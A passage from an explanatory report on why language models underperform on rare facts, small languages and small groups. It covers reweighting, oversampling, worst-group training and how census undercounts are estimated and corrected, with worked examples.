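Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) and found that under plain gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam, a common training method for language models, was less sensitive to the problem. It divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so parameters with small gradients can still change quickly. The simple version of gradient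 dilution therefore fits plain gradient descent better than it fits how developers train these models.

But noise can still slow the learning of rare facts under Adam. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies that each appeared between 1 and 256 times. Some models used 16-bit arithmetic and others simulated a 4-bit format. When trained on biographies alone, the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures as the 16-bit models to reach the same recall, though their average loss was only 0.5% higher. With the biographies mixed into web text, they needed 1.52 times as many, and their loss was 2% higher.

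The average hid the difference because frequent facts dominate the average. In the test on biographies alone, the most frequent ninth of the people supplied half of the biography text, and the models had already largely learned the facts about them. Lu and Zhang then added random noise to the gradients of the 16-bit models. This reproduced the slowdown from using 4-bit arithmetic for only the gradient calculations, so noise alone can cause such a slowdown.

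Limited storage has the strongest experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or roughly 250 megabytes for a billion parameters. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text to test how facts compete with other text for this space. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%.

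Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. In Gu and colleagues' theory, training uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. If learning more about ordinary web text always lowers the loss more, the biographies get no capacity, even though the model is big enough to hold them all. This is the same conflict as in the previous section, but over capacity instead of a shared prediction.

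The theory correctly predicted that discarding facts can help a model learn more of them. When biographies make up a fixed share of the training text, each one appears more often if there are fewer of them. Accuracy was near zero with all 1.28 million biographies. It rose to 24% when a random 25% were kept and to 40% when 56% were kept, but fell back to near zero at 62.5%. Larger models can learn facts that appear less frequently. In one experiment, the fitted relationship implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

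There is less evidence for the other explanations:

- Forgetting: *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates 10,000 separate memories that fade a little at regular intervals and recover whenever their pattern appears. Rare patterns fade faster than they recover. This shows that steady forgetting could produce the effect, but the memories are single numbers, far simpler than a language model.
- Interference: Models seem to store more concepts than they have separate dimensions for, so the concepts overlap, and weaker ones may get lost among stronger ones. Smith and colleagues' formula takes its shape from this idea. They say that their data are consistent with it but do not single it out.
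- Word choice: Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* argues that this removes correct but rare answers. It can't explain the failures that Kandpal and colleagues found, because their models always gave the most likely token. The right answer had already lost.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model never stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia text leading up to each of 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the text or answer a question placed right after it. They then asked about the fact without that text, in different wordings and in both directions (where did the band first play, and which band first played there).

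By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. Without reasoning first, the model could reliably recall about 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

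Facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so Calderon and colleagues' result doesn't mean that models have stored nearly all facts. Li found that intermediate reasoning helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7. These results plausibly mean that leading models have stored many moderately rare facts that they struggle to recall, but have never stored most of the very rare ones.

### Looking facts up

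A model doesn't need to have memorized a fact if the fact is in a document it can be given. Retrieval finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Models had done worse on rare questions than on common ones, but when Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models, like people, did slightly better on the rare ones. With three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search, models were still more accurate than without retrieval at every level of rarity, and gained most on rare questions.

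The search step can have its own problem with rare names. Many systems use an embedding model, which turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for close matches. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the answer appeared anywhere in the top ten passages:

| Search method | Rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
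| Standard embedding model (NV-Embed) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Embedding model trained on rare subjects (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The standard embedding model works very well for common subjects but does worse than keyword search for rare ones. Zhang and colleagues improved an older embedding model by generating extra training questions about rare subjects and keeping those that seemed easy to learn. The search still missed the answer for about a quarter of the rare questions, and a passage that contains the answer string doesn't necessarily support the answer. Retrieval recovers much of what models lose, but only if someone wrote the fact down and the search can find it.

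### Small languages

A small language here is one with little text in the training data, even if it has many speakers. Amharic, for example, has tens of millions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* cites work in which models did much worse in Amharic and in Sepedi, a South African language, than in languages with more text. The review also describes research in which models were more likely to produce unsafe content in such languages and less likely to follow instructions.

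Making models larger doesn't reliably close the gap, as the mixed results from Ticket-Bench in the previous section showed.

Losing a language is worse than losing a fact, because the user may not be able to ask the question. Retrieval also helps less with a lost language, because a model that is poor at Amharic, for example, will also interpret retrieved Amharic documents poorly.

Developers can raise a small language's share by sampling its text more often. A common rule takes each language's share of the available text, p, and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1:

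training share = p^a / (sum of p^a over all languages)

With a = 1, languages keep their original shares, and with a = 0, they all get equal shares. Suppose two languages have 99% and 1% of the text, and the power a is 0.3. Then 0.99^0.3 is about 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.251, so the small language gets 0.251 / 1.248, or about 20% of training. The table's figures hold if training uses as many tokens in total as the available text contains.

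| Power | Small language's share of training | Average uses of each of its texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

At a power of 0.3, the large language's share of training falls modestly, from 99% to 80%, but the model sees each text in the small language about 20 times. Sampling a text 20 times has much the same effect on the objective as multiplying its loss by 20, which is a form of importance weighting. Neither gives the model any new sentences. The repetition increases quickly for smaller languages. A language with 0.01% of the text would get about 6% of training at the same power, and the model would see each of its texts nearly 600 times.

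Too much repetition can harm a model. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training a model with about a billion parameters on one set of documents for 100 passes. Its loss on the text fell and then leveled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply within ten. This test is harsher than repeating a small language within a large mixture. Gu and colleagues' models learned biographies over about a hundred passes when the biographies made up a high enough share of the mixture, although the wording varied from one pass to the next. Some repetition is probably worthwhile, but a developer who watches only the loss could easily miss the point at which it stops helping.

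### Transfer and competition

The other languages in the training mixture can improve a model's performance in a small language by teaching the model things it can reuse there, such as shared vocabulary, similar grammar, or facts that are true in any language. They can also worsen it by taking up capacity that the model needs for the small language.

Gu and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence of competition here, but they used biographies, and their theory assumes that the two kinds of text share no information. Languages overlap a lot. If a model already knows Spanish, learning Galician should take much less extra capacity than learning an unrelated language, so I expect Galician's threshold to be lower.

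Size and similarity would then both matter, and growing a model might not affect every language equally. Held and colleagues' results are loosely consistent with this, since growth affected regional varieties of English unevenly, although the varieties share nearly all their grammar and vocabulary.

Facts may carry over between languages less well than grammar does. Li found that page views on English Wikipedia predicted whether models knew something about a subject, and that the number of Wikipedia language editions covering it added no predictive power after controlling for page views. The study used only 78 questions, and the number of editions is a poor measure of how much text each one has. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that coverage in many small languages makes up for a lack of coverage in English.

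### When rarity is not the cause

A model can perform poorly in a language for reasons that giving the language more weight in training wouldn't fix. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually works best for the languages that dominate the data it was trained on. It may keep a common English word whole but split an Amharic word into many tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same sentence, a given number of tokens contains a third as much content. Splitting a word into more tokens also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it must produce five tokens and gets each right 90% of the time, it gets the whole word right 59% of the time.

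The script a language is written in can also affect how well models handle it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a study in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters than on those in the native scripts, even when the models seemed to understand what the user wanted. Latin-letter versions may also be rarer in training data, so the study doesn't rule out rarity as the cause.

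Text quality can matter as much as quantity. Gu and colleagues added very short summaries to a collection of Wikipedia biographies while keeping the collection's total share of the training data at 10%. When the summaries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A model could therefore perform much worse than the token count suggests in a language whose available text is mostly boilerplate or bad machine translation. Filters for low-quality text can worsen the problem by removing text in dialects.

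Finally, the test may be wrong. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that tests of rare facts usually accept a single answer, although reliable sources may differ. In an early version of Li's test, about 12% of the questions drawn from the Wikidata database in the three hardest tiers used an ambiguous name, such as "Putnam" in a question about when it was founded. Models had also been marked wrong for correct answers to five tier 7 questions, all of which moved down to tier 5 after Li corrected the official answers.

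Bad translations can make a small language look harder in the same way. A comparison with people, like the one Kandpal and colleagues made, would help detect this. If fluent speakers also fail the questions, the problem is probably in the test.

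## Reweighting, oversampling and worst-group training

Sampling a small language more often gives it more weight in training. A developer can also multiply the loss on a group's examples, discard some examples from other groups, or optimize the model for whichever group it performs worst on. These methods are easy to try because they need no new data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for improving how language models use their training data.

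### Weighting a sample to match a population

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor so that the sample represents a chosen target population. If the target is the real population, the factor is

weight = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the dataset)

A group with 2% of the users and 0.5% of the training data gets a weight of 4, and everyone else gets about 0.985.

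Survey statisticians do the same thing when they weight each respondent by one over that person's chance of selection. If a survey interviews 1 in 1,000 city residents and 1 in 100 rural residents, each city respondent stands for 1,000 people and each rural respondent for 100. These weights equal the ratio above multiplied by a constant (the population size divided by the sample size), and a constant doesn't change which model has the lowest weighted loss. Statisticians who designed a sample know everyone's chance of selection, but a developer who collected text from the web has to estimate it.

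Weighting to match the population gives each group its population share of the objective, so a group with 2% of the users gets 2% of the objective. Developers who want a small group to count for more choose a different target, often equal shares for all groups.

Some schemes that are also called "reweighting" can harm a small group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a popular one that chooses weights to make group and outcome look unrelated. In one setting, 13.5% of a small group had a medical condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. The scheme then gives the group's sick members a weight of about 0.79 and its healthy members about 1.03, so the cases that are most important to catch have less influence on the model. The model missed an extra 6% of the group's cases, or about 82 per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed.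 The simulated records were accurate, but if doctors had failed to diagnose many of the group's cases, its recorded rate might have been lower than everyone else's, and the same scheme would then have given the recorded cases extra weight.

### What the weights cost

Large weights make an estimate depend heavily on a few examples. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this cost with

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

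Suppose a dataset has 950 examples from one group and 50 from another, and a developer wants both groups to count equally. To give each group a total weight of 500, the developer weights each example in the larger group by 500/950 ≈ 0.53 and each example in the smaller group by 500/50 = 10. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,263, or about 190. If all examples are equally noisy, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of 190 examples.

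The same formula shows what other changes to the dataset would achieve:

| Dataset, with both groups counting equally | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 190 |
| 50 and 50, after discarding 900 | 100 |
| 1,900 and 50, after collecting 950 more from the large group | 195 |
| 950 and 100, after collecting 50 more from the small group | 362 |
| 500 and 500 | 1,000 |

Fifty new examples from the small group help far more than 950 from the large one, but copying the small group's 50 examples doesn't help, because copies add no information.

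Rolf and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For almost any combination of weights and group sizes, another mix of groups with the same total size would estimate the same weighted loss with less variance. The best mix takes examples from each group in proportion to the product of its share of the target population and the standard deviation of its losses.

### Training for the worst-served group

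Worst-group training looks for the model whose highest group risk is as low as possible. In the earlier example where a model must give everyone one number, and the small group needs 1 and the large group 0, it gives 0.5 whatever the groups' sizes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that adjusts the weights as training goes on:

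1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Measure the model's average loss on a small batch of examples from a group.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss, and go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the first group's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. If the losses stayed the same, that weight would reach 0.98 after ten rounds. Normally the first group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights stabilize.

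The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but not for the finished model's users. The labels are often expensive, and collecting them can be a privacy problem. The variant Hashimoto and colleagues used in their simulation of departing users works without group labels.

Like ordinary reweighting, worst-group training does little once a model fits all its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues compared models trained until they fit nearly everything with models they stopped training early. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" usually, but not always, signal a contradiction.

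| Accuracy for the worst group on test data | Average-loss training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, fully trained | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, fully trained | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, fully trained | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points, which seems a small loss for gains of this size. A strong penalty on large parameter values worked about as well for the two image datasets, but not for MultiNLI.

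When groups are very small, the one with the highest error rate may be the worst only by chance. If a model is wrong 20% of the time for each of 20 groups, and each group has ten examples, then about half the time at least one group will show an error rate of 50% or more, and the training algorithm will raise its weight. *STaR-DRO* (2026) proposes tracking each group's difficulty over time and concentrating on the few that stay hard, because reweighting all groups is more likely to amplify noise when each has few examples.

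A low training loss also predicts test performance less reliably when a group is tiny. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 pictures. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy for this group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The algorithm then gives small groups more weight than it would based on their training losses alone.

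Worst-group training can also try to reduce losses that no model could reduce. Suppose outcomes in the small group vary unpredictably around 1 with a variance of 0.5, while everyone in the large group has an outcome of exactly 0. The two groups' risks are now equal at a shared prediction of 0.75, instead of 0.5 without the noise. At 0.75, the small group's excess loss is only 0.06 and the large group's is 0.56, because the algorithm compares total losses, which include unavoidable noise.

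*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in speech recognition. The models were trained on sets of six languages, using a loss that tends to be higher for longer recordings. Worst-group training gave Spanish a large weight because its many long recordings raised its loss, even though the models handled it well. Compared with ordinary training, this method increased the error rate of the worst language in 7 of 14 settings, and the average error rate in all 14.

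Bartelds and colleagues then compared losses on batches with about the same total length of audio. They also divided each group's loss by the group's current weight plus a constant before updating the weights, so that large weights grow more slowly. The new method lowered the error rate of the worst-performing language in every setting, by up to 47%. Worst-group training may therefore work well when the groups' losses are comparable, but developers should check that they are before using it.

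### How much data should each group supply?

A developer who is still collecting data can choose how many examples to take from each group. Rolf and colleagues model a group's risk as

group risk ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second what it can learn from anyone's. The exponents p and q determine how quickly these errors shrink, and δ is the risk that would remain with unlimited data.

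If the total is fixed, only the first term depends on the mix. Minimizing the average risk over the population then means choosing each group's share of the dataset, a_g, to minimize

sum over groups of (population share × σ² × a_g^(−p))

At the best mix, an extra example must reduce this sum by the same amount whichever group it comes from. Otherwise, the developer could do better by swapping an example from one group for an example from another. The reduction from a small increase in a_g is proportional to

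p × population share × σ² × a_g^(−(p+1))

Setting this equal for all groups gives

a_g proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

When the groups differ only in size, σ² cancels out, and each group's share of the dataset should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p+1). With p = 1, this is the square root. For groups with 10% and 90% of the population, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.949, so the smaller group should supply 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data.

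The next table checks this for 1,000 examples, with σ² = 1 and the other two terms left out.

| Small group's share of the data | Its risk | Large group's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

A developer who cares only about average risk should still overrepresent the small group here, because a 101st example from that group improves the model much more than a 900th from the large group. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group gives the same average risk as training on proportional numbers, but reduces the small group's risk to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

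But the 25% figure is probably too high for many real datasets. In Rolf and colleagues' five datasets, the fitted exponent p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. If both groups had the same exponent in that range, the best share for a 10% group would be between 10% and 19%. The fitted exponents also differed between groups, while the derivation assumes they are the same.

The model also treats δ as fixed, so it leaves out the conflict between groups that need different predictions. In the one-number example with a 10% group, drawing 25% of the data from that group would move the answer from 0.1 to 0.25 and raise the average excess loss from 0.09 to 0.1125. As in the earlier lender example, the developer can undo this by weighting the small group's examples by 0.4 and the others by 1.2.

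### Better data against better weights

To compare the two remedies, Rolf and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed and varied its makeup from entirely one group to entirely the other. The tasks included classifying photographs by whether they showed something that travels by air or by land (with animals and vehicles as the groups), detecting cancer in images of skin lesions from older and younger patients, and predicting the star ratings of book reviews in two genres. They tested average-loss training and importance weighting on all five datasets, and worst-group training on the two image datasets.

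Over a wide range of mixes, the average loss hardly changed while the groups' losses changed a lot. The average rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs. A developer can therefore often choose a mix that is much better for one group and barely raises the average loss.

Importance weighting helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, and its advantage shrank as the mix of groups improved. Worst-group training reduced the groups' losses more than importance weighting did on both image tasks, and sometimes reduced the average loss as well. Importance weighting made little difference on two datasets of personal records and made predictions worse on the book reviews. Neither method helped as much as a good mix of training data.

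Finding that mix in advance is hard. Rolf and colleagues took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the risk formula to it, and used the result to choose the mix for a larger dataset. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or proportional numbers. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of history books in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A developer might reasonably use such a forecast to decide which group to collect more from, but not to set exact quotas.

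Adding training data can also make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues removed 7,401 skin images from the training set, all from one study and all showing benign lesions. On images from the other studies, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one then rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

### Do weights still fade in large networks?

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affected neural networks early in training, but the effect faded if training continued after the networks had separated the classes in the training data. Penalizing large parameter values restored some of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the amount restored depended on settings unrelated to the weights, which makes the penalty an awkward way to control the weights' effect.

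The usual loss function for classifiers explains much of why the effect of weights fades. Once a model gets an example right, the loss on that example is roughly e^(−m), where m, the margin, measures how far the example is on the right side of the boundary between classes. A weight of 10 makes the loss 10 × e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 2.3)), which is the same as reducing the margin by 2.3. As training continues and the margins grow into the hundreds, a difference of 2.3 stops mattering. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this fading based on margins.

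*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure of importance weighting to the loss function instead of the size of the model. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten, and this effect remains important however large the margins grow. The paper's theory covers linear models.

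Newer evidence suggests that weights do work when training is short. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) taught language models facts about housing law in three passes over the data. The groups were parts of the text (answers, citations and other prose), not people. Citations made up 81% of the weight in the ordinary loss and answers only 5%, whereas the new method weighted all three groups equally. On questions it had trained on, a 9-billion-parameter model ranked a true answer above a false one 76% of the time, up from 65% with ordinary training, and it still recalled 98% of the citations. Accuracy on new questions rose only from 58% to 60%.

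So the 2018 finding still holds for networks trained until they fit every example, but it gives little reason to expect weights to fail when a language model is trained only briefly.

### Simple balancing

Simple methods may be enough. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that giving groups or classes equal representation, by discarding or reweighting data, matched the best methods on the standard tests. It also found that group labels mattered most for choosing between finished models, and less during training. A developer might therefore need labels only for the smaller dataset used to compare models, which could save a lot of money.

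Training a network normally, then retraining only its last layer on separate data, can improve accuracy for the worst group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested why, and found that better group balance in the second dataset explained most of the benefit. When the researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority examples while keeping the amount of data constant, retraining gave significant gains only if the second dataset was more balanced than the first. They had suspected a subtle effect of the geometry inside the network, but their experiments didn't support this.

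How a developer balances the data still matters. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes without using group labels. On CelebA and a dataset of online comments, drawing examples from the smaller class more often, or giving them more weight, at first improved the worst group's accuracy, but during long training it collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the few minority examples on which they trained repeatedly.

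Discarding data avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt results on Waterbirds. That dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalizing the two classes meant discarding about 70% of the landbirds, including most of the already rare pictures of landbirds on water. Discarding some of the larger class and repeating some of the smaller one did better than either method alone on two of the three datasets. Equal numbers are not always best, since the best results on MultiNLI require overrepresenting the majority groups.

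### Making new examples from other groups

A developer can generate new examples instead of repeating a few. BRIDGE, which Wang and colleagues tested on short answers from the California science test, uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a fluent English speaker in the style of a real answer by an English learner. A second model, trained to tell real answers from generated ones, then discards those that look artificial. The remaining answers join the training data as top-scoring answers by English learners.

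The experiment used the five questions with about 200,000 answers each, but trained the scoring model on only 1% of the usual training data. This left about 1,400 answers per question, of which between 5 and 26 were top-scoring answers by English learners. Wang and colleagues then added 20 more such answers, either real or made in one of three ways, and repeated each experiment ten times.

They measured how much the scoring model widened the gap between the groups. If human raters give the top score to 20% of fluent speakers and 5% of English learners, and the model gives it to 20% and 4%, the model has widened the gap by one percentage point. The averages over the five questions were:

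| 20 extra answers | How much the model widened the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Real answers | 0.90 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.31 |
| BRIDGE | 0.67 |

Adding copies made almost no difference. BRIDGE's generated answers did better than real answers on average, and overall scoring accuracy barely changed. But the differences were often smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the improvement was statistically clear mainly on the questions where the original problem was larger. On the fourth question, the gap widened by 1.70 points with BRIDGE, compared with 1.56 without any extra answers. It is too early to conclude that generated answers are better than real ones.

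Another weakness of the measure is that it counts only how many English learners receive the top score, so a model could close the gap by giving top scores to weak answers while still missing strong ones. Separate error rates for strong and weak answers would show whether this happened.

BRIDGE also assumes that style and content can be separated. That is plausible for a science question with a clear scoring guide, but much less so for an essay, where the score also measures the writing. Wang and colleagues did not test essays. If English learners explain a concept in a way that fluent speakers never do, the generated answers won't include that explanation.

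### When nobody from the group is in the data

Reweighting cannot add information about a group that is absent from the training data. The group's importance weight would be its population share divided by zero, and worst-group training would have no examples from which to compute the group's loss. Generated examples can replace the missing ones, but everything in them comes from other groups or from what the generating model learned from other data.

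This problem is easy to miss when only part of a group is absent. Suppose a speech dataset contains 50 speakers of a dialect, all from one city, although half of the dialect's speakers live in villages and sound different. A weight of 10 makes the 50 city speakers count as 500, and the training loss for the dialect may fall to almost nothing even though the data contains no village speech. Worst-group training would then shift its focus to another group, because the measured loss for the dialect is low.

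## How census undercount is measured and corrected

A census, like a training dataset, has no record of the people it missed. Governments mainly estimate the undercount by counting part of the population again and checking how many of those people also appear in the census. In the United States, the Census Bureau does this with a post-enumeration survey, which visits households in a random sample of blocks after the census.

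### Accurate totals and wrong shares

Every census misses some people, counts others twice, and includes a few it shouldn't, such as babies born after census day. The net undercount is the number of people missed minus the number of extra records, as a percentage of the true population. If this is negative, there is a net overcount.

For 2020, the Census Bureau (2022) estimated a net undercount of 782,000 people, or 0.24%. The standard error was 0.25 percentage points, so the result is not statistically significant. Chance in which blocks were surveyed could easily produce a figure this large even if the census total were exactly right. Yet the Bureau also estimated 18.8 million omissions. The count included about 7 million duplicates and other wrong records, as well as 11 million people whose details the Bureau had imputed (filled in statistically), often because a household had reported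 only its size. Together, these almost offset the omissions.

The errors did not cancel within each group. Minus signs in the table mark undercounts.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 | Was the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% | Yes |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% | No |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% | No |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% | Yes |
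| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% | Yes |

The differential undercount is the difference between two groups' undercount rates. Between non-Hispanic White and Hispanic people, it grew from 2.37 percentage points in 2010 to 6.63 in 2020. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says the undercount also rose for Black people and on reservations, but neither increase was statistically significant in the Bureau's tests. The 2020 survey's standard errors were generally 60–80% larger than in 2010, because the Bureau had planned a smaller sample and the pandemic then reduced the number of households that answered. A real increase for Black people could therefore easily have gone undetected.

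The National Academies consider these differences more worrying than an error in the total, because governments mostly use census figures to divide something fixed, such as seats in Congress or a budget. Suppose a region has 900,000 people in one group and 100,000 in another, and a census overcounts the first by 1% and undercounts the second by 9%. The counts are then 909,000 and 91,000. The total is correct, but if the government divides $100 million by population, the smaller group gets $9.1 million instead of $10 million. If the census had instead missed 2% of each group, the total would be wrong but each group would still get the right amount.

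The survey found significant errors in the 2020 counts of 14 states, compared with none in 2010. The National Academies describe a simulation in which the American Redistricting Project corrected those counts and reapportioned the House. Florida would have gained three seats instead of one and Texas three instead of two, at the expense of Minnesota, Rhode Island and Colorado.

### Estimating the people both counts missed

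Dual-system estimation uses the number of people found in both the census and a second count to estimate how many people both missed. This is necessary because the second count also misses people, so adding the people it newly found to the census total would not give the true population.

Suppose a census correctly counts 90 people in a neighborhood, a survey finds 80, and 72 people appear in both. The survey found 72 of the 90 people in the census, or 80%. If it was equally good at finding people who were not in the census, it found 80% of everyone. Its 80 people are then 80% of the population, which must be 100. In general,

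matches / first count = second count / true population

and rearranging gives

true population = first count × second count / matches

Here 98 people appear in at least one count, and the estimate is that two more appear in neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and the formula also works for two overlapping collections of text.

The formula gives the right answer, apart from sampling error, under these assumptions:

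1. Being in the census does not change a person's chance of being in the survey. If people who filled in the census form refuse the survey because they feel they have already answered, matches become too rare and the estimate too high.
2. The people who are harder for the census to find are not also harder for the survey to find.
3. Staff can tell correctly whether two records describe the same person.
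4. Neither count includes duplicates, invented people or people who belong somewhere else.
5. The population does not change between the two counts, or the statisticians can allow for everyone who moved, died or was born.

The Bureau works hard to satisfy the first assumption by running the survey separately from the census and having the survey's staff draw up their own list of addresses. To address the fourth, it checks a sample of census records from the same blocks, estimates how many records are wrong, and subtracts that number from the first count. It also has to leave out records with too little information to match.

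Small matching errors can substantially distort the estimated undercount. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, the census counts 950, the survey finds 900, and 855 are in both. The estimate is 1,000 and the undercount is 5%. If staff fail to link nine of the 855 pairs, about 1%, the estimate becomes 950 × 900 / 846, or about 1,011, and the undercount becomes 6%. When the true undercount is one or two percent, an error of that size can be as large as the undercount itself.

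### When the same people are hard to find twice

The second assumption is the least realistic, because someone who moves often or distrusts the government may well be missing from both the census and the survey.

Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 800 people have a 95% chance of appearing in each count and 200 have a 50% chance. On average, the counts are as follows.

| | Easy to count | Hard to count | Everyone together |
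|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First count | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Second count | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Matches | 722 | 50 | 772 |
| Estimate | 800 | 200 | 958 |

Pooling the groups gives an estimate of 860 × 860 / 772, or 958 people. This is too low because the first count overrepresents people who are easy to find, so the second count found 90% of the people in the first count but only 86% of the whole population. Both counts missed 52 people, but the pooled estimate implies that they missed only about ten. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 1,000.

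Unequal chances of being counted don't bias the estimate if they affect only one of the two counts. If the second count had given everyone the same 80% chance of being found, it would have 800 people and 688 matches, and the estimate would be 860 × 800 / 688, which is exactly 1,000. A survey that works differently from the census is therefore very useful, even if it misses more people.

The Bureau has long made separate estimates for groups defined by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, and whether people own or rent their homes. More recently it has used logistic regression, which predicts each person's chance of appearing in a count from several of these characteristics together. Both approaches work only if people with the same recorded characteristics are about equally easy to find. Suppose the 200 hard-to-count people are really 100 with a 90% chance of appearing in each count and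 100 with a 10% chance. Each count still finds 100 of them, but now 82 appear in both, and the estimate for the group is 122 instead of 200. Statisticians call this error "correlation bias," and a larger sample does not reduce it.

### Checking against births and deaths

Demographic analysis avoids the problem by not looking for people at all. It builds up the expected population from records:

population = births − deaths + people who moved in − people who moved out

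For 2020, the Bureau used this sum to estimate the population born since 1945, when birth records were complete across the country, and used Medicare enrollment for older people. It then compared the result with the census. This is a good test of correlation bias because a child with a birth certificate is included in the calculation whether or not anyone mentions the child to an interviewer.

The survey and demographic analysis differ most clearly on children under five. In 2020, the survey put their undercount at 2.79%, while the middle version of demographic analysis put it at 5.4%. The 2010 figures were 0.72% and 4.6%. Correlation bias is a plausible explanation, since a parent who leaves a baby off the census form may well leave the baby out of the survey interview too. The National Academies consider demographic analysis generally more accurate unless something suggests otherwise.

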